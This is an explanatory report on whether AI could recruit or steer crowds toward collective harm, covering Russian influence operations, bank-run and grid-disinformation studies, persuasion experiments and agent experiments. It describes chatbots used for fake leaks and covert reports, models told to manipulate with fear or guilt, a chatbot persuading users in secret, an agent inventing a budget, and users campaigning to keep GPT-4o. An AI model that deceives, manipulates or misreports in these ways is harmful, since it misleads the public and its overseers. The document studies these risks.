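An operator who pays people does not have to find ones who agree with the cause. The Senate committee cites an investigation by the Russian news organisation RBC, which estimated that the IRA spent about $80,000 supporting 100 American activists who organised 40 protests, or about $2,000 per protest. That is ten times the Houston figure, but unlike the IRA's invented Texans, these organisers had friends and contacts of their own.

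Russian handlers have since used Telegram, a messaging app, to pay for sabotage in Europe. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a young British drug dealer, had arranged the attack with a Telegram account called Privet Bot, which prosecutors linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Earl recruited an accomplice, who helped find others. A British court jailed Earl for 17 years in October 2025. In May 2024 a Ukrainian teenager started a fire at an IKEA shop in Vilnius. Lithuanian prosecutors said that organisers linked to Russian intelligence had promised him €10,000 and a BMW.

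Paying people largely solves the free-rider problem, and a handler who advertises to thousands needs only one or two to reply. But people who will burn a building for a stranger are not very dependable. After the fire, the account told Earl that he had acted without approval and could not be paid for it.

Two fires are serious crimes but not mass action. A handler who wanted many fires on one night would need recruits who waited for a signal, and Earl did not wait. But the known cases may make the method look less effective than it is, because investigators are more likely to catch careless recruits than careful ones.

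According to prosecutors, human handlers did the negotiating for both fires. Language models could probably have helped translate or keep up many conversations at once, but neither case provides evidence that they did. The word "Bot" in an account's name does not show that software wrote its messages.

### A research centre with a hidden owner

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) gives better evidence of AI's part in a covert operation. OpenAI had banned accounts belonging to a Russian group that targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The group appeared to control the Social Research Center through an invented woman named Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre presented itself as a platform for research on Latin America's Indian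 diaspora and the region's relations with India. It recruited local people, who apparently did their research in good faith without knowing who they worked for.

| Activity | ChatGPT's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to a superior | Helped to write them, the main use that OpenAI saw | Operators decided which successes to report |
| The centre's research | Apparently little, since much of the published work looked original | Local employees did the research |
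| False leaks | Made fake documents and wrote scripts for audio recordings | Operators chose the stories to invent |
| Events at schools | Not clear | Operators posed as officials, and schools held the events |

The first row is surprising for an operation that became news because of AI. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign content. Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) emphasises that they used the chatbot to update their bosses. However, OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products, so the operators may have made other material with a different company's model.

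The operators wrote the internal reports for their bosses rather than for the public, which makes the reports useful evidence but also gave the operators reason to exaggerate. The possible exaggeration matters most for the claims about schools. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) says that the operators tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda. About a related incident from May 2026, Bot Mutiny says only that the operators claimed to have used a fake email address in the name of an education authority. There is better outside evidence for the false leaks, since some spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5, the highest rating it had given to any operation it had disrupted. The rating is a judgement of how far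 the material spread and does not show how many people changed their behaviour.

OpenAI also banned an Iranian group that had used ChatGPT to generate batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies. The group also invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, including one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, ran nearly 100 of these articles. The articles probably reached more people than the comments did because real editors published them to readers who already followed the outlets.

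OpenAI concluded that both operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. Using employees who did not know who they worked for may be the least modern part. Ten years earlier, the IRA had paid an American activist about $700 to teach 12 self-defence classes in a local park. He did not need to share its aims or even know it existed, because it only asked him to teach.

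## Can people be led into collective harm without knowing it?

The self-defence teacher paid by the Internet Research Agency did not know who employed him. People can also cause harm together without knowing that they belong to a crowd. Suppose a false notice of cheap electricity persuades 100,000 households to charge their cars at the same hour. Each household only wants to save money, but together they may overload the power lines. This is unwitting coordination, in which people do the same thing at the same time for their own reasons and cause a harm that none of them intended.

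Each person in such a crowd is doing something lawful for their own benefit, so neither the free-rider problem nor fear of arrest restrains them. Someone who wants to cause the harm needs enough people to receive and believe a message, but those people don't have to sympathise with the aim. For a bank run, people may only need to expect that others will believe the message.

### Why depositors run from a sound bank

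Banks lend out much of the money that people deposit, so they cannot repay everybody at once. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 how this can make a healthy bank fail. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) gives a simple version of the theory, which the invented example below uses.

A hundred people have each deposited £1,000. The bank keeps £30,000 in cash and has lent out £80,000, which its borrowers will repay in full next year. By then it will owe its depositors £102,000, including £20 of interest each, and it will have £110,000. The bank is therefore solvent. But if more than 30 people ask for their money today, the cash runs out and the bank closes. A receiver then has to sell the loans in a hurry for 60% of their value. That raises £48,000 for the 70 depositors who are still waiting, or about £686 each. If everyone rushes to the bank, each person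 has a 30% chance of being among the first 30, so withdrawing brings an average of

0.30 × £1,000 + 0.70 × £686 ≈ £780.

| | The others stay | The others rush to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves her money in | £1,020 | £686 |
| She tries to withdraw | £1,000 | £780 on average |

Staying is better by £20 if the others stay, and withdrawing is better by £94 if they run. If a depositor thinks the probability of a run is p, she does better to withdraw when

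94p > 20(1 − p),

which is true once p exceeds about 17.5%. So a woman who knows that a rumour is false should still take her money out if she sees a one-in-five chance that the others will panic. If enough depositors reason as she does, they cause the failure they feared.

A run can sustain itself this way only if a forced sale of the loans would raise less than the deposits that the cash cannot cover. Here the sale would raise £48,000, and those deposits total £70,000. If the receiver could sell the loans for £72,000, even the last depositor in the queue would get her £1,000 back, so nobody would need to hurry.

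### False rumours and weak banks

False rumours have seldom destroyed sound banks. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) used language models to search old newspapers and identified 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934, almost entirely before federal deposit insurance. More of these banks survived than failed. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59% of those that suffered a run failed, while banks in the strongest tenth seldom failed after a run. The paper also identified 53 runs on national banks that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion. Only about six of these banks (11%) failed, and they were weak or fraudulent.

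The 11% may be somewhat too low, because a journalist could more easily call a run groundless after the bank had survived it. Depositors at the time also had to queue at a counter, which gave bankers hours or days to find cash.

The run on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 was much faster. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs UK study shows* (2025). The bank had lost heavily on its investments. Many of its customers were technology start-ups whose founders followed one another on Twitter, and some openly discussed withdrawing there.

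*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) examined whether Twitter worsened the run at SVB and other American banks. The researchers had no hourly deposit records, so they used falls in banks' share prices to measure the run's severity. Tweets posted during the run might have resulted from a bank's troubles, so the researchers compared banks by how much people had tweeted about them beforehand. In the paper's 2025 revision, banks that had been heavily tweeted about before the run lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value than other banks. Among banks already vulnerable to a run, more tweets beforehand also predicted larger deposit outflows that quarter.

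The results have changed since the June 2023 draft, in which Cookson and colleagues put the additional loss at 6.6 points and found that negative tweets led to immediate falls in share prices. In the revision, the volume of attention amplified the risk of a run, particularly when people retweeted posts widely, but negative sentiment did not. This fits the payoff table, since a depositor who sees everyone discussing her bank has reason to expect withdrawals whatever the tone. Still, share prices reflect what investors think as well as what depositors do, and the banks that people tweet about may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. The study is fairly good evidence that Twitter worsened a run on vulnerable banks, but it does not test AI.

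Attention seems to matter in calmer times too. In *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times*, Gam, Liu and Xu (2026) studied non-core deposits at American banks from 2009 to 2022. These include large deposits above the insurance limit and money placed through brokers. When profits fell, these deposits left more readily from banks that got a lot of attention on Twitter. The researchers put the difference between the most and least discussed thirds of banks at 74%, but that figure is shaky because the baseline for the least discussed banks was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They found no such pattern for core deposits, which include most everyday accounts.

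### From 500 answers to £1 million

In February 2025 the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a British study of AI-generated bank rumours. Tech Monitor reports that they asked 500 UK residents how they would respond to such rumours. In all, 60.8% said they were likely to move their money, 33.6% extremely likely and 27.2% somewhat likely. The study projected that 1,000 adverts carrying such a rumour would lead at least 405 people to move their money, and that £10 of advertising could shift up to £1 million.

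The projection assumes that people read each advert as attentively as they would a poll question. Most people scroll past adverts, and many who stop will not have an account at the bank in question. The projection does allow for some people not following through, by counting only 405 of the 608 in every 1,000 who said they were likely to act. But intentions are a poor guide to action. In the Hong Kong survey described earlier, 17% of students planned to march and 3% did.

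Some invented but not unreasonable rates show how much this matters. Suppose that 2% of the adverts get a proper reading, one reader in five banks with the named bank, 60.8% of those customers say they would move their money, and 18% of them do so, as in Hong Kong. Then 1,000 adverts move

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.608 × 0.18 ≈ 0.4 people.

The study's £1 million works out at about £2,500 for each of the 405 people. At 0.4 people per 1,000 adverts, the total moved would be about £1,000. If 1,000 adverts cost £10, an attacker trying to move £100 million would need £1,000 of advertising on the study's figures and roughly £1 million at the lower response rate. Almost anyone could afford the first sum, but the second would require an organisation with money.

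Both calculations leave out how depositors who never see an advert react when they notice others withdrawing their money. This reaction turns withdrawals into a run, and a poll that questions people one at a time cannot measure it. The 60.8% figure also doesn't measure what AI added, because a person could write the same rumour in a few minutes and advertise it for the same price.

### False discounts and false road closures

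Two simulation studies examined whether false messages could disrupt a city without anyone hacking its systems. *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020) began with a survey of 5,124 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read a message, apparently from either a stranger or a friend, announcing half-price electricity for part of the evening. They rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change when they used electricity and how likely they were to forward the message.

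People tend to overstate what they will do, so the researchers converted each rating x into a probability in three ways: x/10, (x/10)² and (x/10)³. A rating of 5 becomes 50%, 25% or 12.5%. They then simulated how the message would spread among a million people and estimated that between 3.2% and 26.8% would act on it, depending on the conversion, how many people first received it and how it spread. Nobody observed what people did, so even the lowest estimate could be too high.

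The blackout came from a second simulation. The layout of London's distribution network is confidential, so Raman and colleagues built a substitute from street maps, assuming power lines run beside roads and every building is a home. They also assumed a heavily loaded grid, in which a line shuts off if its load rises more than 10% above its normal peak. In one scenario, 15% of households had electric cars and the notice went directly to 30% of the population. The resulting blackout affected from 5.6% to 100% of residents.

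That range is too wide to be much use as a forecast. The result also depends heavily on how much spare capacity the lines have. In another scenario, 35.4% of consumers lost power when lines could carry an additional 10%, compared with 5.9% at 15% and 1.4% at 20%. The study shows that a false discount could in principle overload a strained network, but it does not show that London's network is strained enough for this to happen.

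Several of the same researchers studied road traffic in *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks* (Waniek, Raman and colleagues, 2021). Of 3,301 people who saw a text message about an accident, 89% rated their likelihood of taking another route at 6 or more out of 10. The figure was 97% of 1,000 people for a "road closed" sign and 50% of another 1,000 for a message advertising a big sale at a shop. The high figures are little evidence of gullibility, since it is sensible for drivers to obey road signs.

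Waniek and colleagues simulated a day of traffic in Chicago, with more than 5 million journeys, under a range of assumed responses rather than using these ratings to predict behaviour. When half the drivers avoided ten stretches of road falsely reported as closed, 9.3% of drivers had a slower journey and 7.3% a faster one. Closing a road can speed up some trips, an effect known as Braess's paradox. About 1,100 journeys took at least an hour longer when a quarter of drivers believed the false information, and about 29,300 when three-quarters did. The larger number is about 0.6% of the day's journeys, but an hour's delay could be serious for an ambulance.

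The simulated drivers took the shortest route by distance and did not consult live traffic information, and the false closures went uncorrected for 24 hours. Real drivers with navigation apps might avoid the congestion. An ordinary journey in the model took 22.6 minutes, close to the 23.2 minutes in a national driving survey, but this does not show that the model predicts what drivers do when they are deceived.

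In both studies, real people only answered surveys, and the blackouts and traffic jams were simulated. Neither study tested AI. The researchers used short, fixed messages that anyone could have written, so any advantage from AI would have to come from making such messages more convincing or reaching more people.

### Real cases

A false rumour caused queues at a British bank in May 2019 without any use of AI. WhatsApp messages claimed that Metro Bank was about to fail, and customers in west London lined up to withdraw savings and empty safe-deposit boxes. The bank denied the rumour and survived.

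None of the studies of banks, power grids or roads documents a real run, blackout or traffic jam that AI caused. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, classifies the British study as research and warnings and reports no actual run caused by AI. The entry dates from February 2025, so it cannot rule out a later case. Crowds have gathered because of other kinds of false information. For example, people lined the streets of Dublin for a Halloween parade that did not exist, but that crowd did little harm.

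### Insurance, spare capacity and corrections

Deposit insurance changes the payoff table. If the state guarantees the £1,000, a depositor who stays gets at least that much whatever the others do, so she has no financial reason to run. American insurance covers up to $250,000, and Gies College of Business (2025) explains that people and businesses with more than that watch their banks more closely. Most of SVB's deposits were above the limit. The British limit is £120,000, so most people moving about £2,500 each would have had nothing to lose by staying. Some may still withdraw because they do not know about the insurance or fear a delay in accessing their wages.

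Banks have other defences. If the bank in the example could borrow £70,000 against its £80,000 of loans, it could pay every depositor without a forced sale. A bank can also suspend withdrawals while examiners check its books. Correia and colleagues found temporary suspensions in 28% of the historical runs that banks survived. Suspension stops customers racing to withdraw first, but they cannot pay their bills in the meantime, and people who expect a suspension may withdraw sooner. A suspension also has to come quickly, because a bank can lose $42 billion in a day.

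Inertia also protects banks. Correia and colleagues call depositors who do not react to bad news "sleepy". If 70 of the 100 depositors in the example never withdrew, the other 30 could withdraw all their money and the bank would stay open. AI assistants that watched for trouble and moved customers' savings automatically would weaken this protection, even if every assistant was acting in its own customer's interest.

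In the scenario that Raman and colleagues simulated, the power grid needs spare capacity in its lines rather than more power stations, because the lines fail before the electricity supply runs short. Upgrading lines is expensive, so they suggest warning the public, for example through local television. There could be little time to warn people, and they did not simulate the effect of a warning.

A believable correction should work better against a false discount than against a bank rumour. A household that learns there is no discount has no reason to charge the car early, whatever the neighbours do. A depositor who learns that a rumour is false must also trust that other depositors know this and will leave their money in the bank. A public denial can help create that common knowledge, but it also draws attention to the bank, which Cookson and colleagues found to be dangerous.

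Banks cannot easily test their denials on real customers during a panic. *Bank Run, Interrupted* used a language model to play depositors who saw a viral panic post and then one of several randomly assigned messages from their bank. The researcher checked the model's answers against human ones and used the model's answers to simulate how withdrawals spread. This is an inexpensive way to compare many messages before an emergency, but neither simulated depositors nor survey respondents have savings at stake.

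## Can AI move people to act, or only to agree?

Most research on persuasive AI measures what people say after talking to a language model, not what they do. For example, a depositor who says in a survey that she would empty her account has not yet withdrawn any money. Whether a crowd forms depends on what people do after the conversation, and on how much they must give up to do it.

### Four levels of influence

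The table separates four levels of influence, using an invented dispute over a new road.

| Level | What a resident does | What researchers have measured with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changed opinion | Comes to oppose the road | Answers on attitude scales |
| Stated intention | Says she will join a protest | Spending plans, willingness to sign |
| Cheap action | Signs a petition or gives £1 | Real signatures and small donations |
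| Costly or risky action | Sits in front of a bulldozer and may be arrested | Nothing comparable |

Changing people's opinions may not change what they do, partly because the people who are persuaded may not be the ones who act. Suppose 60 of 100 residents favour the road and 40 oppose it. One chatbot makes the 60 much less keen, but they still mildly favour the road, so none of them signs a petition against it. Another chatbot changes nobody's opinion but shows the 40 opponents where to sign, and 15 of them do. A researcher who measured only opinions would conclude that the first chatbot was more powerful.

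Cost matters too. Suppose people act when the benefit they see in acting exceeds the cost, and a conversation adds an amount b to the benefit. It changes the behaviour only of people for whom, beforehand,

0 ≤ cost − benefit < b.

Suppose a conversation with an AI raises the value that each of 1,000 sympathisers places on acting by £2. It would add 200 signatures to a petition if 200 of them were within £2 of signing, but only three protesters if three were within £2 of risking arrest. Risky action also tends to depend on what other people do, whereas anyone can sign a petition without waiting for others.

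### Signing a petition

AI can get people to take actions that require little effort, such as signing a petition. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), language models talked to 14,779 British adults about real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated. The researchers counted a signature only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website, agreed to receive updates and submitted the form. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 points in the second.

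The first experiment also included a tedious task in which people could click up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks on average, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. Clicking took little effort, but more than signing did, and the evidence that the AI increased it was weaker than the evidence for signing.

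Conversations that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt. In the second, the researchers compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping them plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

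The correlation of 0.05 is based on only 15 points, and its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship could exist. The stronger evidence is that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already had. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues regard the change in opinions as persuasion and the rise in signing as mobilisation, which is mainly what an organiser needs to gather a crowd.

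Experiments on conspiracy theories also found that AI can change people's beliefs with little effect on their actions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models that promoted a theory increased belief in it but had little effect on the mock social media posts that people then wrote. Models that argued against a theory changed both beliefs and posts.

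Sometimes people already hold the relevant belief but don't know what to do about it. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans, some of whom discussed inflation with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. The conversation left their understanding of economics and their uncertainty about inflation largely unchanged, but it altered how their expectations affected their planned and actual spending. The assistant generally advised them to cut back. If millions of households took similar advice in the same week, shops would notice the drop in spending, even though nobody had changed those households' view of the economy.

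### Against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The human persuaders included 132 members of the public, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the policy issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000.

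The AI systems were still more persuasive than the humans. Compared with a conversation about a neutral topic, debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems outperformed the canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary members of the public by 8.2. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

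The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent another eight hours practising against it. The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. The number of claims closely predicted how much people changed their minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

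To measure action, the fourth experiment gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity, or to an AI about something else. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence, about three times as much. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but Claude's lead of 14.7 pence is fairly certain.

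However, the size of a crowd depends on how many people come, and the AI's lead in the number of donors was less than threefold. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and the rest of the AI's advantage came from donors giving more. The canvassers also had to type, although they might have done better face to face, and they could not paste in prepared answers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may have less of an advantage over persuaders whom people already know and trust.

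The effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They also gave people from the fundraising experiment a new £1 and could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. This fading would matter much less to someone who needs a crowd for one evening than to a charity that wants regular donors.

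### When manipulation made little difference

Google DeepMind's study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also tested whether manipulative tactics make an AI more effective. It had 3,590 participants in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. One group read information cards that favoured one side. The other groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. For one of these groups, the researchers also told the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt.

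After measuring beliefs, the researchers offered participants two commitments, one free and one that cost part of a small bonus. The petitions, funds, charities and food supplements were invented, but participants learned this only afterwards. The table shows where talking to the AI had a significantly larger effect than reading the cards.

| Subject | Belief | Commitment without payment | Commitment of money |
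|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Yes, signing a petition | No, donating |
| Finance | Yes | No, asking to see an adviser | Yes, investing the bonus |
| Health | Only some reversals of belief, when told to manipulate | No, asking to see an adviser | No, paying for a trial of a supplement |

Persuading people to act was not always harder when they had more to lose. In finance, the AI persuaded people to risk money but not to request free advice, perhaps because investing let them profit from the strategy they had just chosen. Some effects may also have been too small to detect. Still, the AI changed behaviour less than one would have expected from measuring beliefs alone.

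The researchers used another language model to count manipulative tactics in the conversations about public policy. The tactics appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it did not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs, obtained signatures or raised donations. In finance, the instructions did help to strengthen beliefs people already held. In health, Gemini without the instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening such beliefs. Reducing the number of manipulative replies would therefore remove something objectionable, but might not make the model much less persuasive.

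Results from one country may also not hold in another. Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. King (2026), writing for DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, adds that success in one subject did not predict success in another and that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. DeepMind's safety rules nevertheless include a threshold for dangerous manipulation.

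### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, people agreed to discuss a particular subject. A company or government that secretly controlled a popular chatbot might prefer to influence people while they used it for other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this kind of influence with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

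Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a question with two possible answers. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because nobody can be forced to sit through an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot.

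A one-point shift could decide a close referendum if enough people used the chatbot, but it would add very little to a crowd. In the invented city described earlier, raising the share of sympathisers from 50% to 51% would increase the crowd from 250 to 255 people, even if the new sympathisers were as willing to act as the old ones. The effect may be small partly because the chatbot could influence users only when economic policy came up. A chatbot that kept changing the subject to economic policy would have more opportunities, but its users would be more likely to notice.

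Hidden persuasion has another disadvantage for an organiser, who must eventually tell people openly where to go and when. The organiser can still hide who is making the request. The Internet Research Agency, for example, openly advertised its rallies in Houston while concealing that it was Russian. The eight-week experiment is therefore good evidence against secret campaigns in which an assistant slips arguments into everyday conversations, but it provides little evidence about campaigns that make open requests under a false name.

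### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People may also act for an AI that has not asked them to. GPT-4o, which had a warm and often flattering manner, was the default model in ChatGPT until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. Users protested, many using the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the older model for paying subscribers. In January 2026 the company announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users campaigned again, and some filled the live chat during an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but the company withdrew the model as planned.

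Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed 1,482 social media posts about the first withdrawal and found two main motives. Some people depended on the model for their work, and others were attached to it as a companion. Losing the choice of model helped turn their separate complaints into a collective protest.

There is no good evidence that GPT-4o directed the campaign. Its users had formed their attachments separately, in private conversations, and most had no reason to know one another. OpenAI's decision gave them the same grievance on the same day, and the hashtag helped them find each other. Although this consumer campaign is lawful and fairly sympathetic, it shows that a model can gain supporters without planning to, and that its developer can mobilise them by accident.

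The campaigners mostly did things that took little effort. They posted messages and signed petitions, and some said they had cancelled subscriptions. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which could be several hundred thousand people for a service with hundreds of millions of users. One petition to keep the model attracted about 20,000 signatures, so probably fewer than one in ten of the people who kept returning to it signed. The campaign is weak evidence about what such people would do if they received a risky request from a model they loved, because they apparently received no requests of any kind from GPT-4o.

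### Risky action, which nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI can get people to take part in risky collective action. Researchers have studied AI's influence on people more broadly, and the UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants. The obstacle is ethical, since a researcher cannot use an AI to recruit people for a riot and count how many come. Even the Hong Kong researchers who randomly gave students incentives to attend a protest chose a peaceful one, and they did not use AI.

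One reason to expect AI to work at this level is that the people who became more likely to sign in the petition study already agreed with the cause, and such people are also the most likely recruits for a crowd. A small effect could be enough. In the invented example above, the crowd stalled at 250 people because the next 750 would not go until they saw 300 others going. If an AI persuaded 50 more of the 10,000 people organisers had reached, the crowd would grow to 3,050. That is an effect of half a percentage point, about a fortieth of the largest average effect on petition signing.

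The argument against applying these results to riots is that signing a petition involves almost none of the things that keep people away from a riot. The experimenters paid people to stay in the conversation, the actions were safe, and many participants could feel good about them afterwards. A conversation cannot make arrest at a riot less likely or ensure that anyone else turns up. People who approve of a cause may also have moral objections to violence, which don't arise when a charity asks for donations.

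Getting an audience is difficult too. Suppose an organiser contacts 100,000 people and 1% of them stay for a seven-minute conversation. Even if the AI then worked as well as it did on petitions, it would produce

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.197 = 197

additional signatures, or about 0.2% of the people contacted. This is close to the effect of Facebook's reminders to vote. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage may be the main bottleneck, the stage that most limits how many end up acting.

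Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if persuasive AI worked as well outside experiments as it does in them, its effects should be visible, because every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use it. He finds no evidence of such effects. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects real-world influence to be harder than the experiments suggest. The lack of visible effects is a good reason to doubt that AI is already causing very large changes in behaviour, but a weaker reason to rule out small ones, since detecting Facebook's effect on voter turnout took an experiment with millions of people.

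How far the experimental results can be extrapolated depends on the kind of crowd. Sending an abusive message or moving savings with a banking app takes about as much effort as signing a petition and carries little risk, so the experiments are reasonably relevant to harassment campaigns and bank runs. Many people would still refuse to send abuse, however easy it was. The objections to extrapolating are much stronger for arson or street violence. Each conversation would probably have little chance of recruiting someone, but an AI system can hold many conversations at once.

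## Have AI agents already organised or hired people?

Besides persuading people, an organiser has to find them, give them a time and place, arrange money and a venue, and deal with whatever goes wrong on the day. AI agents have attempted most of these tasks in public, usually for harmless purposes. Much simpler software attempted a few of them years earlier.

### Bots that asked for volunteers

*Botivist* (Savage, Monroy-Hernandez and Hollerer, 2015) describes an early test of whether software could recruit strangers. A set of Twitter accounts looked for people who had just used the Spanish words for corruption or impunity, then asked them, three at a time, to suggest solutions together. The accounts' profiles said that they were bots. The software chose whom to approach, but a researcher wrote the messages and activists polished them.

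The bots made 376 of these calls, which named 1,128 people. About 16% (175 people) replied. The software randomly assigned each person to one of four appeals.

| Appeal | What it added to the request | People who replied, out of 282 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | 94 (33%) |
| Loss | A warning that cities might suffer otherwise | 31 (11%) |
| Gain | A suggestion that cities might improve | 27 (10%) |
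| Solidarity | A slogan about standing together | 23 (8%) |

The plain request worked best, although activists commonly use the other three appeals and earlier research had found them effective when people made them to each other. The warning about loss, in particular, led some people to question whether bots should be involved in activism. Savage and colleagues report that 81% of those who replied discussed the problem or proposed something, although their figures for the separate appeals give an overall rate of about 88%.

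Replying took one tweet, and the bots contacted only people who were already talking about the subject. People who replied also tended to use activist hashtags more than people who didn't reply. Nobody sent the same messages from human accounts, so the experiment can't show whether the bots did better or worse than a person would have.

### Bots that helped a group to coordinate

People who have agreed to take part can still fail to coordinate. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, studied this problem with 4,000 people in 230 networks. Each of the 20 players in a network chose green, orange or purple, and the group succeeded when no player had the same colour as a neighbour. Players could see only their neighbours' colours. They had five minutes, and their pay depended on how quickly the group finished.

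Groups often got stuck with a clash that no single player could fix, even though every player had made the best choice given their neighbours' colours. In some groups, bots replaced three of the players. The bots usually chose whichever colour reduced clashes, but some versions chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. A random choice could briefly make things worse for the bot's neighbours, which pushed them to change colours and sometimes helped the whole group get unstuck.

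When the bots chose at random 10% of the time and held the three best-connected positions, the median time to a solution fell from 232.4 seconds to 103.1. Seventeen of 20 such groups finished, compared with 20 of 30 all-human groups. In another experiment with 340 people, telling players about the bots made no detectable difference.

Of the nine combinations of randomness and position, only this one clearly beat the all-human groups (p = 0.015). A strict correction for making nine comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006. A test of all the conditions together did find a difference, so the benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

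All the players wanted the same result, so the free-rider problem hardly arose. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) later introduced that problem in a game where 1,024 people could contribute to a shared benefit or keep their money. Cooperation usually declines in such games, but it rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when bots intervened in players' choice of partners. In both studies, the researchers had already recruited the players and paid them to be there, an advantage that organisers lack.

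### Twenty-three people in a park

Language-model agents have had to find their own participants. The AI Village is a public experiment, run by AI Digest, in which several agents pursue a shared goal. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and they talk in a group chat that visitors can join. In May 2025 the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes what followed.

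One agent wrote the story, a science fiction piece called *Resonance*, in the first few hours, and another began turning it into slides. o3, an OpenAI model that took charge of finding a venue, made up a budget. Over the next 26 days the agents sent eight emails to venues. One venue cost $7,500, and the agents had no money.

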